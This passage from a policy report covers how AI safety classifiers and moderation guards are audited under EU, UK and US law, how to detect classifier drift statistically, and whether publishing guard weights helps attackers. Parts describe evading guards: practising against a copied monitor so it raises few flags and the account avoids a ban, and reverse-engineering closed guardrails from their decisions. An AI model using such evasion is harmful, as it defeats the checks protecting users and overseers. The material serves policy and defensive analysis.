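OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. It does meet its notice period in some cases. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that three image models got six months' notice in 2026. None of the contracts that Facchini read guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

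Facchini argues from this that audit evidence expires when the provider changes the model, even if the bias it documented persists. But the 2025 responses aren't labelled with the model that produced them, and Facchini repeated each model's run only once, so the study can't show how much results vary when nothing has changed. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew by about a quarter in five weeks, and Facchini can't say whether this was a real change or noise.

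### Does the argument apply to gatekeepers?

The claim that evidence expires applies at least as strongly to classifiers that allow or block requests and posts as to models that screen startups. In both cases, control is divided between the provider and the deployer. But people constantly try to bypass the classifiers, which isn't true of the startup models, and each new bypass gives the provider a reason to change the classifier.

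Pinning the main model doesn't keep its safety filters fixed. Among the providers whose documents Facchini examined, only Anthropic promises without restrictions that its pinned models will stay fixed, and even that promise doesn't cover safety filters. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026 with the same weights but a new filter, and the biology classifier changed again in August. A customer that had pinned Fable 5 would have had at least three different sets of safeguards in the model's first three months.

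The claim that bias persists is less certain for gatekeepers. The findings on sexual orientation support the claim, because several providers' classifiers have shown the same fault over many years. Other biases vary a lot between classifiers; for example, the two image filters had opposite results on Jamaican English. An auditor could expect a new moderation model to have trouble with the word "gay", but would have little basis for predicting how it will treat Jamaican English.

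Biases could also move, as they did at DeepSeek. If a provider starts sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, an audit that counts only refusals will show a large improvement, even though virologists might still be getting worse answers than everyone else. Repeated audits of gatekeepers should therefore count refusals and fallbacks separately.

Facchini exempts models that an organisation runs on its own computers. The same applies to open-weight guards, which change only when the deployer changes them. The audit can still become outdated if users start writing differently, but the deployer can investigate that change in inputs with its own logs.

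### Sending the same 500 prompts twice

Suppose a deployer sends the same 500 prompts to its gatekeeper every month. In March the gatekeeper blocks 50, and in April it blocks 70. The deployer wants to know whether the gatekeeper has become stricter or the increase is ordinary variation.

A common test treats the two months as separate samples. It compares the difference between the two rates, 10% and 14%, with the difference that chance would typically produce:

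*z* = (0.14 − 0.10) / √(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.95

The 0.12 is the average of the two rates. The value of *z* is just below the 1.96 required for significance at the usual 5% level, so the deployer would conclude that it had no clear evidence of a change.

This is the wrong test, because the prompts are the same in both months. Much of the variation it allows for comes from the possibility that April's prompts happened to be worse than March's, which can't be true here. The deployer should compare each prompt's result in March with the same prompt's result in April.

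| | Blocked in April | Allowed in April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked in March | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Allowed in March | 25 | 425 | 450 |
| Total | 70 | 430 | 500 |

The verdict changed for 30 prompts. If the gatekeeper were no stricter than before, about half of those would have gone each way. Instead, 25 became blocked and only 5 became allowed. McNemar's test measures how lopsided the split is:

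χ² = (25 − 5)² / (25 + 5) ≈ 13.3

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1 time in 3,000, so the gatekeeper has become stricter on these prompts.

The deployer should also count the changed verdicts, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. If 25 prompts had become blocked and another 25 allowed, the total would still be 50 and McNemar's test would give zero, but one verdict in ten would have changed. Sending the whole set twice on the same day would show how many verdicts flip when nothing has changed. If none do, even a few changed verdicts a month later are a sign of drift.

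To find out whether the change is an improvement, someone needs to read only the 30 prompts whose verdicts changed. If most of the 25 newly blocked prompts are harmful, the gatekeeper has got better at catching them. If most are harmless, over-blocking has increased. Comparing scores would also show smaller changes, including ones that haven't yet pushed any prompt across the threshold.

A deployer that tested a gatekeeper every week at the 5% level would expect two or three false alarms a year from random variation in the gatekeeper's verdicts. It could demand stronger evidence by dividing 5% by the 52 tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.1%. The result in the example would still meet that threshold.

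Borderline prompts are the most likely to reveal a change in the classifier, but the share of them that is blocked won't match the share blocked in real traffic. It also makes sense to keep some prompts private, as Apollo Research did with its attacks on Claude Code's classifier.

### Recording changes without delaying patches

Pinned versions are the most obvious remedy, and they work well for many moderation classifiers. A forum that screens for insults loses little by staying on last year's model for a few months while it tests the new one. But a pinned version keeps its known weaknesses. For this reason, *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* argues that providers should document changes instead of avoiding them. If a tester finds a universal bypass for weapons advice, customers should not be able to keep using the old classifier until it is convenient to switch.

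Putting a version record in every response takes little effort and doesn't delay a patch. In 2016, Wikimedia's edit classifiers returned a version number with each score, and Wikimedia advised people who stored scores to discard them when the number changed. It also published suggested thresholds for each model, such as 0.173 to catch 90% of damaging edits, in a form that other software could apply automatically. A small forum without a statistician could have safely used such a service.

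Some commercial services already provide part of this. A developer's forum post, *Choose the latest Moderation model*, shows a response from OpenAI's moderation service that names the model it used, text-moderation-007. The developer had not specified a model and was getting this older one, which failed to flag "Which artist could help with a murder?" The model name in the response made the cause easy to find.

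The usefulness of a version record depends on the provider's rules for updating it. In Facchini's study, Claude Fable 5.1's answers shifted while the model name in the responses stayed the same. A gatekeeper's record should change whenever the provider alters the weights, the policy or the threshold. Auditors would still need to repeat their tests to catch faults and changes that the provider didn't notice or record.

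Facchini also wants a new audit whenever the model changes. This is more sensible than a fixed timetable such as New York City's, which lets employers rely on an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. But a provider that patches its guard every week can't commission a five-million-query audit each time. Each new version could instead get a short test on a fixed set of prompts, followed by a full audit if enough verdicts had changed.

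Facchini's proposal that providers announce changes in advance would work for planned replacements but not for urgent patches, because the announcement could alert attackers to a weakness before it is fixed. The provider could instead install an urgent patch immediately and publish the new version number and test results a few days later. It could also withdraw the old version from customers but let vetted auditors use it for a few months, so they could compare the two.

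## Which laws and institutions can require an audit

Some regulators can require a company to hand over a moderation service's logs, while researchers have to ask and can be refused. Regulators' powers depend mostly on who runs the classifier and how many people use the product, so the same classifier can be subject to a yearly audit on one website and none on another. The European Union has detailed rules, but they protect people who post on platforms much better than people who ask chatbots questions.

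### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 23 platforms and two search engines that had to have a yearly audit in 2025.

Under the law (Council of the EU, 2022), the platform hires and pays an independent auditor for these audits and must give it access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it can't work for the platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. Its opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the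 platform has a month to say what it will change, and it can reject a recommendation if it explains why.

The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can cut confidential or security-sensitive details from the public version, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, receives the full report. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law.

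*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds rules on how to do the audits. Its introductory recitals name content moderation among the systems that need particular attention. They also call for tests, which could include independently reproducing a company's accuracy figures or attacking the system. An auditor who did all this would audit a moderation classifier better than any outsider has so far. But the recitals only explain the regulation and are not binding. According to Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, the binding articles require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts".

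### Published error rates

All but small companies must report on their content moderation at least once a year, and the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. The largest platforms must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states.

The breakdown by language matters because a good average can hide a high error rate in one language. According to leaked Meta documents cited by the EFF, an American digital rights group, the company's terrorism classifiers wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. But Arabic is not an official language of any EU country, so a platform could follow the rule without ever publishing a figure for it.

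The Act also doesn't define an error. In its report for the last quarter of 2023, TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* counted an automated decision as wrong if the company had later overturned it, which gave an error rate of 1.4%. This is a share of the decisions to act against a video or ad, so it isn't a false positive rate, and it leaves out everything the classifier missed. It also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If a platform overturns decisions only after appeals, then

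share of removals that were wrong = share overturned / (share of wrongful removals that users appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

If users appealed a fifth of wrongful removals and won 70% of those appeals, 1.4% of all removals being overturned would mean that 10% were wrong. A platform could lower its published error rate by making appeals harder, without improving the classifier.

### What the auditors tested

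The first audit reports came out in late 2024. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined 19 of them. Auditors found that 12 platforms complied with the general reporting duty, which includes error rates, and 10 complied with the extra duty that includes the breakdown by language. To check duties of this kind, most auditors read documents, interviewed staff and compared samples of the published reports with the company's internal records.

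Checking a reported figure against the company's records can catch a copying error, but not a bad measure. A figure based on overturned decisions will match the records even if most of the classifier's mistakes are missing from them. To find those mistakes, an auditor would have to sample posts and judge them afresh.

Several auditors declined to vouch for the algorithms. The accounting firm EY, in its audit of YouTube, gave no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may repeat their programmers' biases. Holznagel argues, reasonably, that these risks are why auditors should test them. Holznagel focuses mainly on recommender systems, which choose what users see, but EY's wording is broad enough to cover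 moderation classifiers too.

EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including ones on statements of reasons and appeals, because the Commission was investigating them and might have contrary evidence. An independent opinion would have been most useful on these obligations, since an open investigation suggests that something may be wrong.

The audited company often also supplies the standard it is audited against. Google's (2024) report on YouTube and X's (2025) report on its own platform include management's assertion that it complies, and accountants normally check such assertions. But EY agreed with Meta that it would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. EY therefore used Facebook's own definition, 72 hours, for the DSA's requirement to handle complaints "without undue delay". Holznagel does credit the reports with making such internal definitions public for the first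 time.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, took a tougher approach. It assessed X's handling of systemic risks even though the Commission was already investigating it, and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. By Zornetta's count, FTI found X non-compliant with nine obligations. X then changed auditors, while other platforms kept theirs, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). KPMG reports that in the next round X received no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations.

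X may have fixed its problems during the year, or the new auditor may have been more lenient. The public can't tell which. The law limits how long an auditor may stay but sets no minimum, so a platform can replace a critical auditor after one report. A fixed term of several years would make this harder, and so would letting the regulator choose the auditor.

Across all platforms, the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds. KPMG, one of the auditors, calls this steady improvement. The figures are rough. For example, Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any platform, but its second auditor gave opinions on whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each as an opinion on every obligation in that article.

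Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* describes the audits as more useful on average than the risk assessments that platforms write about themselves, even though the platforms pay for both.

Researchers may eventually learn more about classifiers than the auditors have. Under the DSA, a national regulator can order a very large platform to give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A team like Hartmann's could ask for data that no black-box audit can provide, such as a sample of real posts with the classifier's scores and the platform's final decisions. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would expose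 trade secrets or seriously weaken its security. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

### Classifiers bought from a supplier

If a very large platform uses OpenAI's moderation service, the platform is responsible for the audit, not OpenAI. The auditor therefore has to get access to the classifier through the platform. The Commission's audit rules require the platform to give auditors access to the systems, staff and premises of relevant subcontractors, and to help them when a contractor holds the information they need. But the platform can only give auditors what its contract entitles it to. An ordinary customer of a moderation service has no obvious right to see the training data or the provider's own test results, so a platform would need to negotiate audit rights before signing the contract.

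When the Commission suspects that a very large platform has broken the law, it can demand information from any business likely to have it, including the supplier of the platform's classifier. It can also inspect that business's premises and require explanations of its algorithms. A supplier that gives misleading answers or refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover. But the investigation concerns the platform's conduct, and a supplier doesn't break these rules by selling an inaccurate classifier.

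A forum with two million users could rent the same service without ever being audited. Unless it was a small company, it would have to publish an error rate, which it could calculate only by labelling its own posts. A thousand such forums could use one classifier without any of them giving an auditor a reason to examine it.

Bloch-Wehba and colleagues note that European data protection authorities can also carry out audits as part of their investigations. Their powers cover companies of any size that process personal data for someone else, so they could audit a moderation supplier. However, they would check how the supplier handles personal data, and would consider a classifier's error rate only if it affected that handling.

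### Appeals against a removed post

A service that hosts users' content must give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, stops the user's payments or suspends an account. The statement has to describe the facts, cite the rule and disclose whether automated tools detected the post or took part in the decision. This applies to even the smallest hosting companies. They don't have to name the classifier or reveal its score and threshold, so the user doesn't learn whether the post was a borderline case.

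On all but small platforms, the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so the platform can't leave the complaint to a second classifier. A user who loses can go to a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide and charges users little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees. The body can't force the platform to restore the post, but the user can still go to court.

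KPMG found that 43% of reports in the second round of audits contained a negative opinion on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. This was the worst result for any obligation. Negative opinions on internal complaint handling also became more common.

These rights don't fit chatbots well. When Fable 5 sends a virologist's question to a weaker model, the virologist gets a worse answer, but the company has not removed a post. The DSA does require a company to give reasons when it suspends part of its service. A lawyer might argue that switching to a weaker model counts as a suspension, but would first have to show that the chatbot qualifies as a hosting service.

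### Guards under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and request access to a model through an API or to its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

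A guard is probably not a general-purpose model in its own right. The Act defines such models by the wide range of tasks they can perform, and a classifier that only labels text as safe or unsafe performs a single task. The answer is less clear for guards adapted from general language models, because they can keep some of the original model's abilities. In Young's tests, two guards sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them.

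The European Commission can still examine a classifier when it oversees the model that the classifier protects. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons. Anthropic relies partly on its biology classifier to reduce this risk, so the Commission could hardly judge whether Anthropic had done so without asking how many dangerous requests the classifier misses. Anthropic left that figure out of its August announcement. The Commission would have a less obvious reason to ask how many harmless biology questions the classifier blocks.

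A moderation classifier that a company sells separately looks more like what the Act calls an AI system, which is software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems apply to uses it lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and policing, but the list does not include content moderation in general. The same classifier could therefore count as one of a model's safeguards when it screens a chatbot and as a lightly regulated system when it screens a forum.

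Companies that build products on a general-purpose model, such as the developer of a study app, can complain to the Commission if they think the model's provider has broken the Act. The student whose question the guard blocked has no equivalent right to appeal.

### New York's compulsory bias audit

New York City requires bias audits of software that screens people for jobs and promotions. The law behind this, Local Law 144, doesn't apply to gatekeeper models, but it deals with a similar split between the company that builds a tool and the company that uses it. Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, summarises the main duties, which have applied since July 2023. An employer must commission an independent audit before using such a tool and renew it every year. It must also publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

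The city's rules prescribe the calculation, which the DSA leaves to companies and their auditors. For a tool that selects candidates,

impact ratio = share of a group that the tool selects / share of the most-selected group that it selects

If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors must calculate this ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

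A law on gatekeepers should compare the shares of acceptable posts that are wrongly blocked, instead of copying this formula. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks 4% of acceptable posts about one group and 1% about another. It allows 96% and 99% of them, which gives an impact ratio of 0.97. That looks almost perfect, even though the guard is four times as likely to wrongly block an acceptable post about the first group.

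Another of the city's rules would suit guards better. It lets several employers rely on one audit that pools their data, as long as each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Deployers that share a guard could likewise split the cost of an audit, and each could add a sample of its own traffic to check that the results hold for its users.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the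 Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little proactive checking and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Waiting for complaints is a weak way to police hiring tools, because rejected applicants rarely know what caused their rejection. It would be just as weak for a hidden classifier like the one Fable 5 had at launch.

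Since January 2026, Illinois has instead required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and the state's Human Rights Act explicitly bans using AI to discriminate (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act gives the regulator, Ofcom, powers over search engines and services where users share content. Ofcom can demand information from anyone who appears to have it, which could include the supplier of a moderation classifier. It can also make a company demonstrate its algorithms in real time, and can commission a report from an outside expert at the company's expense. A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Unlike the DSA, the Act lets the regulator decide when an outside examination is necessary, so a classifier may not be examined until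 Ofcom has a reason to do so.

Services must also let users complain about content removals. This includes complaints that an automated tool removed a post in a way the terms of service didn't provide for.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to covering safety classifiers. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks and the effectiveness of their mitigations, such as a classifier against biological weapons. Describing the use of outside assessors is a much weaker duty than having to hire one and publish the findings.

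New York State's RAISE Act will add safety and reporting requirements for frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue when it takes effect in January 2027, according to GLACIS (2026). Both laws concern severe risks, so neither is likely to help someone when a classifier blocks their harmless post or question.

The Federal Trade Commission can require outside audits when it settles a case, as it did with Facebook in 2012. It can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it asked seven companies with companion chatbots how they test and monitor their products for harm to children. A useful answer would have to cover any classifiers that screen the conversations, but the FTC does not have to publish the answers.

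### Reviews that a company agrees to

A company can also promise to give outsiders access. For example, Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review the automated-research section of its February 2026 Risk Report. METR found the section's conclusion inadequately supported and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response in its staff survey as a negative answer.

METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. It would be useful to judge the conclusion and the company's evidence separately for classifiers too, because a reviewer might believe that a classifier works well and still find the evidence too weak to prove it.

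The review seems to have had some effect, because METR wrote a second version to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. But the review dealt with one section unrelated to classifiers, and Anthropic could have declined to share anything.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has more leverage because it appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic has authorised the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust could, for example, ask an outsider to read the red-teaming transcripts that staff left unread after the contractor-traffic gap. The directors it appoints would find such a request hard to ignore.

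The arrangement is still weaker than a legal duty. Anthropic granted the Trust this authority and could presumably change it. A blocked user or a worried deployer cannot make the Trust act, and the Trust has no authority over other companies' classifiers. Unlike AISI, though, it doesn't depend on a continued invitation.

### Demands and objections

Civil society groups want more than most of these laws provide. The EFF asks companies to audit their automated systems regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. It also wants human moderators to decide appeals, and companies to audit any outside vendors they rely on. Auditing vendors would help close the gap around shared classifiers, if the vendors agreed to it.

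Bloch-Wehba and colleagues want the law to require audits, and they set four conditions: independence, access, publicity and expertise. They suggest that a state authority, an industry body or an institution with several kinds of members could accredit the auditors, as long as neither government nor industry can easily capture the process.

An auditor with access to a platform's decisions can check wrongful removals for much less than the cost of the five million queries Hartmann's team needed, which few companies would want to pay for every year. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 removed posts at random, has people judge them again and finds that 14 should have stayed up. The true share is then very likely between 0.8% and 2.3%. Repeating this in all 24 official EU languages would take 24,000 judgments, or 200 hours of work at 30 seconds each. A very large platform could easily afford that,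 even if it paid two people to judge each sampled post. Measuring how much prohibited content a classifier misses would cost far more, because such posts are rare among the ones it allows.

Companies also worry that audits will leak trade secrets or show attackers where a classifier is weak. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues accept that such concerns can be legitimate and propose tiers of access, so that a regulator sees more than the public does. The DSA's redacted reports work this way. Overall error rates should stay in the public version, since an attacker learns very little from knowing that a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, but could learn much more from a list of the requests it missed.

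There is better evidence for the objection that audits turn into box-ticking. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues warned of this after watching a compliance industry grow around EU data protection law, and many of the first DSA audits support their warning. Holznagel proposes barring auditors from skipping rules under investigation and requiring them to state what they think the law requires. FTI worked under the same law as EY and produced a more critical report, so better audits are possible without new legislation. X's change of auditor suggests that such audits may not be good for the auditor's business.

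Governments can also abuse audit powers. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues point to Russia, where recent internet regulations are meant to increase state control. The EFF urges lawmakers not to pass laws that force companies to use automated moderation, even indirectly. An audit law that punished only under-blocking could do this by accident, because the safest response would be to block more. Requiring error rates for both over-blocking and under-blocking would reduce that pressure.

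Someone whose post or question a classifier has blocked will find that the options depend heavily on where the block happened.

| Type of gate | Possible auditor | Access | Publication | Remedy for the person blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large platform's own classifier, EU | Yearly auditor, the Commission, vetted researchers | Data, systems, staff and premises for auditors; requested data for researchers | Redacted audit report; accuracy by language every six months | Reasons, free complaint, dispute body, court |
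| Classifier that a very large platform rents, EU | The same auditors, through the platform; the Commission directly if it suspects a breach | Whatever the supplier must provide by contract or on the Commission's demand | In the platform's reports | The same, against the platform only |
| Smaller platform's classifier, EU | National regulator | Information and inspections during an investigation | Yearly error rate, unless the company is small | Reasons; complaint and dispute body, unless the company is small |
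| Guard on a general-purpose model, EU | The Commission or experts it appoints | Documents, programming interface, source code | No general duty to publish the results | No right of appeal under the AI Act |
| Classifier on a platform or search engine, UK | Ofcom or an outside expert | Information and live demonstrations | No automatic publication | Complaint to the service |
| Guard against catastrophic risks, California | Third parties that the developer chooses | Whatever the developer allows | Description of the plan and of outsiders' role | None specific to blocked requests |
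| Guard that a company opens to review | Invited reviewers such as METR | Whatever the company agrees to share | Depends on the agreement | The company's own feedback or appeal form |
| Open-weight guard | Anyone | The weights, but not a deployer's settings or logs | Up to the auditor | Complaint to the deployer, if it accepts them |

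## Whether publishing a guard model helps defenders more than attackers

Anyone can audit an open-weight guard model without a law requiring access or an invitation from the provider, but anyone can also download it to practise getting past it. Providers can instead publish only some parts, such as the policy without the scores, or the weights without the training data.

### What a provider can publish

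| Published item | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The guard's existence | Users can tell that a classifier affected their answer, and can complain | A reason to look for a way around it |
| Its policy | Users can dispute a rule, and auditors can label examples by the right standard | A list of subjects to disguise and of subjects the rules leave out |
| Test results | Deployers can compare guards and plan for mistakes | Little from overall error rates, a lot from a list of missed requests |
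| Scores | Deployers can choose thresholds, and auditors can see near misses | A signal that a new wording is getting closer |
| Weights | A fixed copy to audit, adapt and retrain | Unlimited practice that the provider can't see |
| Training data | Auditors can trace mistakes to bad labels and check for overlap with test sets | Gaps in coverage and, for some subjects, a collection of dangerous text |

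Publishing the weights carries the most risk because it lets attackers practice without the company seeing. In the earlier example, OpenAI's monitor flagged about 42 of an attacker's 52 attempts. With an exact copy of the monitor, the attacker could make most of the failed attempts privately and send only the wordings that work. The company would see few flags and might never ban the account. The copy is less useful if the product runs a different version or combines the guard with other checks.

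Defenders benefit from privacy too. A hospital could test a downloaded guard on patients' messages without sending them to another company.

Open-weight guards are rarely fully open. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the training data for several of them. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard rely on in-house data, and the list doesn't give the number of examples for Llama Guard 2, 3 or 4. NVIDIA's NemotronGuard is an exception, with a named dataset of 514,617 examples.

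### Ciphers, army bases and classifiers

Arguments for openness in security often start with Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who published rules for military ciphers in 1883. His best-known rule is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a captured key much faster than a whole cipher system.

A guard model has no equivalent of a cipher's secret key. Its weights contain everything it has learned, and changing them means retraining it. Its blocking threshold is a poor substitute for a key, because it is a single number and moving it changes the error rates for every user. Every guard also misses some harmful requests, and anyone with a copy can search for them, whereas a good cipher has no known messages that it fails to protect.

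Kerckhoffs's principle therefore can't show that publishing a guard's weights is safe, but it is still useful advice about what to keep secret. A provider should rely on secrets that are easy to replace, such as private test prompts, and be wary of a guard that works only while its weights are secret.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early paper by Swire, observes that nobody expects a military base to reveal its booby traps, but software developers often have to reveal a lot about their code before other people will trust it. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) explains the difference by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

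| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing a guard's overall error rates falls in the "open-source" category, where disclosure helps defenders and gives attackers little. A list of the harmful requests it misses falls under "information sharing" because it would help both sides. The provider needs the list to repair the guard, and an attacker could use it immediately.

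Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can easily try again and learn from each attempt. A chatbot user can reword a question many times, whereas someone who walks into a minefield seldom gets a second try. Banning accounts that trigger many flags makes repeated attempts harder, which restores some of secrecy's value.

How much attackers learn from each attempt is hard to judge. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) warns that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to make a discovery. Swire agreed in a reply that this learning is often hard to estimate, and added that if attackers need only good-enough information to succeed, there is less reason to withhold it.

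Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when a product has many outside users, its maker can't inform only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to make them install a defence. Small forums running a downloaded guard fit these conditions well. The conditions don't apply to a company that runs its own classifier, because it can tell its engineers about a flaw privately and install the repair itself.

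Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, are more doubtful about openness in AI. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security, where disclosing a flaw often helps because programmers can write a fix within weeks and distribute it cheaply. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

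They hold that publication most helps skilled individuals and small groups who could use the knowledge but couldn't have produced it themselves. Someone typing insults into a forum has no use for a guard's weights, and a well-funded government agency could probably build a rough copy itself.

Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. When the researchers used a detector to discard the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make detectors freely available, and the same reason applies equally to guard models.

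One paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases. But it considers only security, not benefits such as scientific progress, and its main examples are systems that attackers would use directly. Guard models are better candidates for publication because they are a defence, and because one of the main reasons to publish them is to find out whom they wrongly block.

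Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers considering a risky publication ask what the whole field should do. They reject the excuse, which researchers sometimes give, that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Many toxicity filters are already available to download, so withholding one more would protect very little. Developers of specialised weapons classifiers can still decide as a field whether to publish them.

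### When publication pays

These arguments suggest a condition for publishing a guard:

harm per successful attack × (successes if published − successes if secret) < other benefits of publishing

Publishing a guard model is worthwhile if it leads to fewer successful attacks, however harmful each attack is. If it leads to more, the decision depends on whether the added harm outweighs the other benefits, such as fairness audits and letting deployers adapt the model.

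To estimate the number of successes, suppose that a guard has one serious weakness, that *n* defenders are looking for it, and that each has a chance *r* of finding it on any given day. If installing a repair everywhere then takes *s* days,

expected successes = successful attacks per day × (1/(*nr*) + *s*)

In the invented cases below, each defender has a 1% chance per day, and publication triples the rate of successful attacks.

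| Case | Defenders | Days to find | Days to repair | Successes per day | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 2 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 52 |
| Published, provider repairs it centrally | 20 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Published, few defenders look | 4 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 81 |
| Published, deployers update slowly | 20 | 5 | 60 | 3 | 195 |

In the second case, publication more than halves the number of successful attacks. Publication makes attacks more common if only four defenders look for the weakness. It also does so if deployers take two months to update, because finding a flaw ten times as fast helps little while thousands of copies remain unrepaired.

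In the slow case, attackers succeed 143 more times than they would if the guard were kept secret. Allowing thousands of forums to audit and adapt the guard may justify those extra successes if each one lets an insult through, but it is hard to imagine a benefit that would justify them if each could help someone make a biological weapon.

These totals are only illustrative, because a real guard has many weaknesses and publishing a repaired version restarts the search for them. They do show that the decision to publish depends heavily on facts about the deployers, such as how quickly they install updates, and a provider may not know these facts when it releases the weights.

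### What secrecy has bought so far

UK AISI's automated attack on the best-defended systems shows that secrecy hasn't made closed classifiers safe. Outsiders can also learn a lot about a closed guard from its decisions. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes imitations of the guardrails on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each was trained on one type of attack prompt and tested on another. The AUC was about 0.96 in one direction and 0.86 to 0.88 when the two types were swapped, so the imitations could separate allowed prompts from blocked ones fairly well, even for a type of attack that wasn't in their training data.

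These results support Shostack's warning against underestimating what attackers learn. But an imitation can predict most decisions correctly and still be wrong about borderline requests, which matter most to an attacker. Keeping the weights private probably still slows attackers down.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software flaws, compared with limited disclosure, made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. This is a good reason to privately report ways to bypass a guard model before publishing them. It is weaker evidence against publishing the model's weights, because a provider can do that without publishing the prompts that defeat the model.

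Both sides can claim support from Anthropic's work with government testers. Anthropic found that testers discovered weaknesses faster when they had live classifier scores, and that documents about the safeguards helped them choose targets instead of searching blindly. Attackers would benefit in the same way. The testers reported what they found and Anthropic fixed it, so the experience supports giving scores to people who will report weaknesses, but not to everyone.

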